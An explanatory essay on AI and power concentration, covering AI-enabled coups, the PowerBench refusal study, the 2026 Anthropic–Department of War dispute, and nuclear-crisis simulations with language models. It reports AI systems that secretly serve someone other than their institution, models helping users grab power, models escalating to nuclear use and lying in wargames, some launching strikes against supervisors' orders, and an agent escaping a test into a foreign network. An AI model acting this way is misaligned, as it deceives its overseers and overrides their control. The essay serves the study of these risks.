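The first premise explains why coups are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A captain ordered to occupy parliament will probably refuse if he thinks every other unit will stay in barracks, because he would end up in prison, but he may obey if he thinks the coup will succeed anyway. A plotter therefore has to persuade many people at once, and any of them may report him.

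For their second premise, Davidson and his co-authors assume AI far more capable than today's, with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say many researchers and industry leaders find this plausible within five or ten years of 2025. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might cut to less than $1, but they acknowledge that robots still need major technical progress.

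Lawmakers, journalists and officers would resist military AI that obeys a few people and press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him an obvious argument for systems that follow his orders. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Their developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

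One developer could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI by getting far ahead of the others, or a small group within a developer could gain it. Many employees now use their company's newest models before the public can. If AI takes over the research, the company may need few of those employees, and its senior executives could become the only people who know what its best system can do.

Forethought draws three risk factors from this analysis: AI systems may be openly loyal to an institution's leaders, they may appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else, and a few people may have capabilities that nobody else can match. Each factor can operate without the others. A president whose army consists of obedient robots does not need better AI than his opponents, while the leaders of a developer with a large enough technical lead might build their own weapons before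 the army has automated anything. The factors are worse in combination, because a ruler with the best AI adviser could use it to work out how to make the army's systems loyal to him.

### What might stop an AI-enabled coup

**Slow military adoption.** Armies are cautious about new weapons, and a coup by robots is impossible while people do nearly all the fighting. This is a good reason to doubt that such a coup is close, but in the longer term armies may hurry if they think a rival is automating faster. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Suppose an army has 100 battalions and the president controls five automated ones. The other 95 could easily defeat them, but each commander would have to decide whether to move without knowing what the rest will do, while the automated battalions would act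 together on the president's orders. A sensible safeguard is therefore to ensure, well before most of the army is automated, that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Exclusive access is less likely when several developers compete, and so far none has pulled far ahead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that a single leading project would be much more dangerous, but they still see a serious risk with several. Companies use models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months could matter far more if AI speeds up research.

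Competition between developers also restrains developers more than it restrains governments. If the head of one company tries to use AI to take power, the others can help the state resist. But a president who wants obedient AI can buy it from whichever company scrutinises its use least, and more competing suppliers give him more choice.

**Models that refuse.** A soldier's conscience has been an important check on unlawful orders, and developers could try to build a similar check into AI systems by training them to refuse. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often current models refuse to help people shift power. It used 576 requests of three kinds: self-empowerment, where the user gains power without taking it from anyone; disempowerment, where someone else loses power but the user gains none; and power grabbing, where the user takes power from someone else. Another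 192 requests, used as controls, shifted nobody's power but touched on other matters that models tend to refuse. The researchers gave every request to 12 American and 12 Chinese models, and an AI judge decided whether each answer contained any significant help. On a sample of 60 answers, the judge agreed with the majority of human raters 88% of the time.

| Kind of request | Average refusal rate |
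|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

Of the three kinds of power-shifting request, every model refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often. Refusals of power grabbing rose from 13.8% when the victim was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society, while refusals of the control requests did not rise in this way. Models therefore seem to respond to how much power other people would lose. But they still gave some help in nearly 59% of the cases where a user wanted to take power from a society.

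Differences between models weaken even this protection. Across the three power-shifting kinds of request, the most cautious model refused 35.1% and the least cautious 1.0%, so a user who meets a refusal can try another model. There was only weak evidence that models refuse dominant users more often than newcomers, although dominant users are best placed to entrench themselves. Users who identified themselves as AI agents had roughly twice the odds of being refused.

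Martorell and colleagues also found a political bias. Both American and Chinese models were more willing to help someone take power from the United States than to help an American user take power from others. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points, a small effect that matters mainly because the same models answer so many people.

These results are better evidence about ordinary users than about coups. Each request was a single message that named no method, the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, and they did not measure whether the help would have worked. A developer's executives might also have a version of the model without the public version's safeguards. But an AI system with control of real weapons would presumably be trained much more carefully than a general chatbot.

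Even careful training leaves the hard problem of whom an AI system should obey when a coup begins as a dispute about what the law is. Suppose a president postpones an election because of an emergency, the highest court orders him to hold it, and his lawyers reply that the court has no authority in emergencies. If an AI system that runs the police always obeys the president, it may complete his coup. If it relies on its own reading of the constitution, the company that trained it has gained a say in who governs.

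One objection is that an AI takeover is more likely than a human coup, because a plotter who handed an army to AI might lose control of it, leaving the AI in power. Forethought replies that a coup is a danger whether or not developers solve misalignment. If they solve it, someone can align AI with a few people's wishes. If they fail without noticing, a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI turns on the new rulers. Plotters would be put off only if the system were obviously misaligned.

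Ordinary citizens lose their say whether a plotter or a misaligned AI takes control, but the risk of misalignment does affect how likely a coup attempt is. A plotter who took that risk seriously would have a strong selfish reason to wait, and better methods of controlling AI would remove that reason. The risk would reliably deter plotters only if they judged it correctly, and people who attempt coups often overrate their chances.

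### The slower route through surveillance and persuasion

An elected leader can weaken democracy without force, by placing allies in the courts, harassing critics and tilting elections. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding. AI could assist it while being much less advanced than a robot army would require, so this risk could arise sooner.

The cost of mass surveillance can protect people from it. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes a day to read one person's messages. An officer who works eight hours can watch 48 people, so a country of 48 million would need a million officers to watch everyone. If AI could do the same reading for one cent per person per day, the programme would cost about $175 million a year. It would also replace the officers who would have warned a friend, leaked a list of targets or refused to continue.

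A law that permits officials to read certain records may have been harmless when they had time to read only a few. Anthropic raised this concern in its dispute with the US government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company thought that AI had changed what surveillance could do in ways existing law did not anticipate. It also warned that its model might gather more information about Americans than the user intended.

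Rulers also need to persuade people, or at least raise doubts about their opponents. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that AI could help them do this. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are especially informative because people often tell a researcher they have changed their minds without acting any differently.

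The effect on an election is harder to estimate, because people in an experiment pay attention to conversations that many voters would ignore, and a small donation is easier to obtain than a change of party. Still, small effects can decide a close vote. Suppose 10 million people vote, a ruling party's AI talks to 2 million of them, and 3% of those switch from the opposition. Those 60,000 voters would move the margin by 120,000 votes, or 1.2 percentage points. If the opposition can run an equally good campaign, the two may largely cancel out, so the serious danger to democracy is that one side controls the most persuasive systems or the channels through which people encounter them.

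The government's own staff are the remaining obstacle. Forethought imagines a popular president who fills the executive branch with AI that prioritises his directives and only minimally checks whether they are legal. Newspapers protest, officials resign, and a court under pressure lets him continue. Mass resignations could bring a ministry to a halt in the past, but in this scenario more AI can fill the vacancies.

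AI could also strengthen these institutions. An auditor could use it to examine every government contract instead of a small sample, and if a system records each decision, a court could use those records as evidence. But the government usually decides which records auditors may see and how much computing power they get. AI will help restrain a government only if the courts, parliament and press have capable systems of their own and a legal right to the evidence.

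### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

A dispute in 2026 tested a developer's attempt to limit a government's use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, it was undisputed that Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the department used Claude.

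In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision and that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Its spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the uses than about who had the authority to forbid them.

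On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that he wanted the United States to use AI to defend itself and that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

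On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results.

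In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the department no longer claimed Anthropic had secret access to Claude once it was running on military systems. She also thought the government's conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and his department kept negotiating with it afterwards. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but objected to penalties that reached far beyond its own purchases.

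On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in this case, passed in 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", whereas the law in the California case concerns an adversary. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The judges noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and they took seriously the possibility that a model with too many constraints might stop working during a military operation. They attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its opinions.

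The department's evidence included an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Department officials took the questions as a sign that the company might switch its software off. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the ruling, read the law as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion, which does not describe a company that states its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

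Both rulings were in force as of 20 November 2026. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and contract work, but the wider bans remain blocked. A spokesperson has confirmed that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged it on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

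Supporters of the department see an unelected company trying to overrule an elected government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of an AI system that missions depend on, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. This concern is reasonable, and it extends to accountability as well as reliability, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. *AI-Enabled Coups* also lists the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

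Anthropic's supporters think the government is punishing a supplier for openly refusing to do something the supplier considers dangerous. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes other American firms to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from civil-liberties groups, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of power concentration.

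The case bears on two of the proposed protections, although it is not an example of a coup and neither court found that the department had planned mass surveillance. The first protection is AI that refuses improper orders. The appeals court accepted that a model's possible refusal can count as a security risk, so a developer that trains military AI to resist unlawful commands might lose its contracts for doing so. The second is buying military AI from several companies, which *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends so that no single developer can control an army. In this case, having several suppliers weakened Anthropic's limits, because Hegseth could tell the company that many others had never raised such concerns.

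Limits are therefore fragile when they depend on one company's contract, or on the restraint of a government that is itself the source of the danger. Congress could write the two disputed restrictions into law and give independent inspectors the power to check compliance. If Parnell described the department's intentions accurately, the law would hardly interfere with its plans, and soldiers would no longer have to wonder whether a supplier might object in the middle of an operation. The law would not stop a president who was willing to break it. Stopping him would still require people or systems with the authority to refuse his orders and enough independence that he could not remove them for refusing.

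## Military destabilisation: nuclear deterrence and decisions in a crisis

Nuclear-armed states refrain from attacking each other mainly because each expects the other to retaliate. AI could weaken that expectation even if both states want peace, all AI systems work as designed and nobody misuses them.

### Strategic stability and the second strike

Strategic stability concerns both arms races and first strikes. Crisis stability, the part that matters most during a confrontation, exists when neither side expects to do better by striking first than by waiting. It depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked first.

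If both sides can retaliate after a surprise attack, launching one is suicidal, and each side can wait when a warning looks doubtful. If one side loses that ability, the stronger state may be tempted to attack, and the weaker one may want to fire its weapons before it loses them. Knowing this, the stronger state has a further reason to attack first.

Diplomats use the term "strategic stability" more loosely. The United States and China agreed on it at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, points out that they define it differently. The institute also thinks the summit's trade arrangements did not address the hardest subjects, including military technology and AI.

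### Finding the weapons

States protect nuclear weapons by moving them. Suppose a satellite spots a mobile launcher and an attacker fires a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres by then, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker would need around 44 warheads to destroy one launcher. The attacker would need fewer because roads and terrain limit where the launcher can go, and fewer still if it knew the launcher's usual routes.

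AI could make nuclear forces much easier to find. A program can sort through far more satellite images, radar returns and underwater recordings than analysts can, and match faint traces across them. It still needs sensors good enough to pick up those traces, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the threat as coming from AI combined with other new technologies. The targets they describe include missiles, submarines and command systems.

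Suppose a country has 200 launchers and a first strike destroys each with probability p, which better tracking would raise. On average, 200(1 − p) launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is p²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | about 13% |
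| 99.9% | 0.2 | about 82% |

If an attacker's chance of destroying each of 200 launchers rises from 90% to 99%, the expected number of survivors falls from 20 to two. The attacker still faces an 87% chance that at least one launcher survives, which could mean losing one or more cities. That should deter any sane attacker, but the defender may not want to rely on so few surviving launchers.

Small arsenals reach this point much sooner. If a country has 20 launchers and an attacker has only a 90% chance of destroying each one, two would survive on average, but there is already about a 12% chance that none would.

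The assumption of independence is doubtful, because launchers use the same roads and radio procedures, and the same cloud hides them all. Suppose the tracking system works properly on 90% of days, and on those days a strike has a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. On the other days the defender has fooled the system, and the chance falls to 90.9%. The average is still 99% and the expected number of survivors is still two, but the chance that none survives is now about 74%. If the attacker strikes on a day when the defender has fooled the system, about 18 launchers survive, and the attacker may not know beforehand whether it has been fooled.

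No attacker can test a strike on a rival's whole arsenal in advance, so any estimate of its success, such as 99%, would be a guess based on exercises and models. This uncertainty should make a cautious government hold back, but an overconfident one might still attack.

Fear of such a capability can do damage before the capability exists. Inspectors can count a rival's missiles but cannot measure in the same way how well its software recognises submarines. New submarines take many years to build, whereas a tracking program might improve in months, so a planner who waits for proof may respond too late. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the mere fear that their weapons are vulnerable would press even defensively minded states to escalate early in a crisis. A frightened government might plan to launch on warning of an attack, keep more weapons on alert, or let local commanders fire if they lose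 contact with the capital. These measures help deter the rival if the threat is real, but they make an accidental war more likely in either case.

### Time, command and advice

A government that plans to launch on warning has very little time to find out whether the warning is true. Suppose missiles would land in 25 minutes, confirming the radar track takes five, and carrying out a launch order takes another five. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide. If the missiles come from a nearby submarine and arrive in ten minutes, leaders have no time at all. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Faster analysis could give someone in Petrov's position more time to think, but not if commanders use the time saved to act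 sooner.

Surviving launchers are also useless if no order reaches them. In the example with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, suppose there is also a 30% chance that a cyberattack blocks every launch order. The chance of no retaliation then rises from about 13% to 39%. A government that discovers an intruder in its command network also cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to cut the network off.

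A state could automate nuclear retaliation so that it would happen even if an attack killed its leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Automation would remove the chance that leaders hesitate to retaliate, but it would also leave nobody able to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

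Almost no government proposes to go that far. AI is more likely to gain influence through advice, because people can keep the final decision and still depend on a machine for their options and assessments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn that officers may come to carry out a model's proposals with minimal deliberation, which would leave the model in charge in practice, though they did not test this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, has a similar worry about wartime pressure, as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He says China's army wants AI to decide faster than its opponents, but concedes that analysts lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error would start or escalate a war.

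Even when a warning system is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, then 100,000 days would produce about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm has roughly a 1% chance of being real. A commander who has heard that the system is "99.9% accurate" may believe the alarm is almost certainly real. In a severe crisis, when an attack might be 100 times more likely, the same alarm has about an even chance of being real, and the pressure to act on it is greatest.

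### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of how language models behave in such situations. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 runs in all. They scored a peaceful gesture at −2 points and a nuclear strike at 60, so it took 30 gestures to offset one strike.

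All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two simulated weeks. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear actions made up between 0.1 and 0.2% of the actions taken by each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training took nuclear action about 7% of the time. In some runs the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict these jumps. All of these models are now obsolete, but the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 is still good evidence that training makes a large difference.

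Payne set newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, across seven scenarios such as a test of an alliance or a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

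Tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones meant for military targets, were used in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, a much larger attack on the rival's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it threatened a strategic strike or went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
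|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because random accidents in the game could push a nuclear-level move one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other.

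GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

These results are alarming, but the rules of the game explain part of them. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won outright. The game counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model could therefore win with a nuclear strike on the last turn without facing retaliation, which removes most of what deters a real leader. The rules do not explain everything, because when GPT-5.2 played against itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics,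 and that the effect of deadlines cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios that had them.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the largest of these experiments, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

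The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The share that recommended nuclear use was under 2% for every model. The combined share also varied with the country being advised. Averaged across models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since some of these states do threaten early nuclear use.

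The answers were also inconsistent. All five repetitions agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked twice might get both. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however, because the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

Payne's 95% is a share of games, while Jensen and colleagues' 2% is a share of answers, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. A game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, Gemini's rate in the larger study, and the choices were independent, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear strike (1 − 0.981³¹). The rest of the gap probably comes from the competitive rules, the deadlines and the way each side's escalation provoked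 the other.

Other work points to the same sensitivity. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding from the research behind *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 models in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

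### From a simulation to a commander

None of these experiments measured what a commander would do. Payne, like Rivera and colleagues, let models act with no human involved, while Jensen and colleagues recorded recommendations that nobody had to follow. Real leaders hear from advisers who disagree, and they fear for people they know. They can also ask for more time, telephone the other side or propose a conditional deal. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format excluded most of these possibilities. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions and reran them, models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

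It is also difficult to compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions. They cite a US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it offered no nuclear options. The historical record is reassuring but very short. As Payne notes, no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use, so the record cannot show how people behave in a crisis that goes that far.

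The simulations still give good reason to reject any claim by a supplier that a safety-trained model will reliably recommend restraint, because a deadline, a different country's name or simple repetition can change the advice. They cannot be used to estimate the probability of war. A better experiment would put officers through the same crisis with and without a model's advice, tell some of them that the model is often wrong, and see whose decisions change. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers and studying people and models together.

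### The case that AI could make deterrence safer

The argument about tracking assumes that the attacker's methods improve while the defender's stay the same. Suppose the country with 200 launchers adds 800 convincing decoys, and the attacker has 400 warheads and cannot tell decoys from launchers. If each warhead destroys a different target, the attacker destroys 400 of the 1,000 targets, and on average 120 real launchers survive. AI may help the attacker identify the decoys, but it also lets the defender test them against its own recognition software and improve those that fail. The defender could also change its launchers' routes or radio habits, which could make a tracking program trained on the old patterns unreliable.

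An attacker must find nearly all of a defender's weapons at the same time, whereas the defender needs only a few of them to survive an attack. This advantage will probably last a long time for large countries with many submarines. It is weaker for a state with a couple of dozen launchers, few roads and no capable submarines, and such a state may be the first to adopt dangerous practices.

Better information can also calm a crisis. In the warning example, cutting false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would mean about one false alarm over 100,000 days instead of about 100. Each alarm would then have about an even chance of being real, so leaders would be more willing to act on it. But one convincing false alarm may still be safer than a hundred weak ones if some of those come during crises.

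Surveillance can also reassure. A government that can see that its rival's bombers are unloaded and its launchers are in their garages has less reason to fear an attack. An hour-old picture may be enough for this, while an attacker has to know where each launcher will be when the missile lands. In principle, then, states could have enough information to feel safe without having enough to strike. But the same satellites and software can serve both purposes, and a government that sees its rival's satellites overhead cannot tell which purpose they serve.

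The largest nuclear arsenals seem unlikely to become vulnerable suddenly, but this is more plausible for small ones. The other dangers, such as shorter decision times and excessive trust in AI advice, do not depend on whether weapons become easier to find.

### Restraints as they stand in late 2026

In November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count similar commitments from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, and Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement was a modest step forward, because it ruled out something that hardly any government wanted to do. It did not address the tracking of nuclear forces, attacks on command networks, or AI-written advice that a person approves.

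The United States and China went somewhat further in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The American side calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as being set up, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

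A working channel between the US and China for reporting AI incidents could matter in a nuclear crisis. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese military network, Chinese officers might take the intrusion for the start of an attack. A prompt call explaining what had happened could persuade them to wait. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo names an agent's unauthorised access to systems in the other country as a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

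The caller would also have to convince the other side, because a government that really was attacking would say the same thing. Technical evidence such as logs from the escaped agent would help, but sharing logs might expose secrets. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If accurate, this covers far more than nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and Bessent described it once as covering any military decision and once as covering only major operations. "Involved" is also vague,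 because it includes an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets and can hardly be said to have decided.

Verification is harder still. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, no method currently exists for checking whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. An inspector could confirm that a command centre has a human operator and a button, but could not tell how often the operator would overrule the machine in a crisis.

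Some older agreements directly protected each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited the defences that might have made retaliation ineffective. An equivalent for AI would limit the tracking of submarines and mobile launchers. Tracking software would be almost impossible to count, but ships, seabed sensors and satellites are easier to observe. An agreement might therefore start by keeping submarine-hunting forces out of certain waters.

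## Military destabilisation: shifts in power, races and preventive attack

A government whose nuclear forces are secure today may still fear that a rival's AI will leave it helpless within a few years. It might then attack preventively, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later. This can happen even if neither government wants a war and each understands the other perfectly.

### Why promises fail when power shifts quickly

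War is a puzzling choice for rational governments because it destroys part of what they are fighting over. They could instead agree to divide it roughly as a war would, without the losses from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why they may fail to do so. Each government knows more than its rivals about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to lie about both. Governments may also be unable to commit to a deal that one of them will later want to break.

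The second reason, the commitment problem, applies when one state is rising and another declining. The rising state would like to promise the declining state that it will not exploit its future strength. But no court can enforce that promise, and once the rising state is stronger, it will have an incentive to ask for more.

Suppose A and B are dividing something whose present and future benefits are worth 1 in total. If they go to war, the winner takes everything, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B would win with probability 0.5 today, but only 0.2 once A's new weapons arrive. Fighting today is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to B.

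To keep the peace, A can let B have everything until the weapons arrive. After that, A could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and B can have at most 0.3. If d is the weight B gives to the period after the shift, peace is worth at most

(1 − d) + 0.3d = 1 − 0.7d.

This is less than 0.4 when d exceeds about 0.86, and B then does better by attacking. The war destroys 0.2 of the prize, which the two states could have shared if A's promises were believable.

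The speed of the shift matters because it determines d. If B values each year 5% less than the one before and the weapons arrive in a year, d is 0.95. Peace is then worth at most 0.335 to B, so B attacks. But if B's chance of winning falls by three percentage points a year for ten years, A has time to compensate B with a generous share, and some divisions leave both states better off than war throughout the shift.

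Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the "bargaining surplus", the amount the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, a very patient B attacks because its chance of winning will fall by 0.3, while the bargaining surplus is only 0.2. An advantage to striking first has a similar effect, since a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. Conceding strategic territory can too, if it suddenly makes the other side much stronger.

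Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war. He does not think it caused the First World War by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

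Other political scientists think this theory is incomplete. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that it does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. In the worked example, war resolves it because the winner takes everything permanently, but a real war might leave A damaged and still rising. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the theory predicts rising states will keep the peace while they grow, yet they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war. The model therefore describes one route to war, and a government could not conclude from it that only the declining side is dangerous.

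### Whether AI could shift power that fast

The most extreme shift would be a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The state would have to be able to disarm or defeat any rival without unacceptable losses and prevent rivals from catching up, which better drones alone would not allow.

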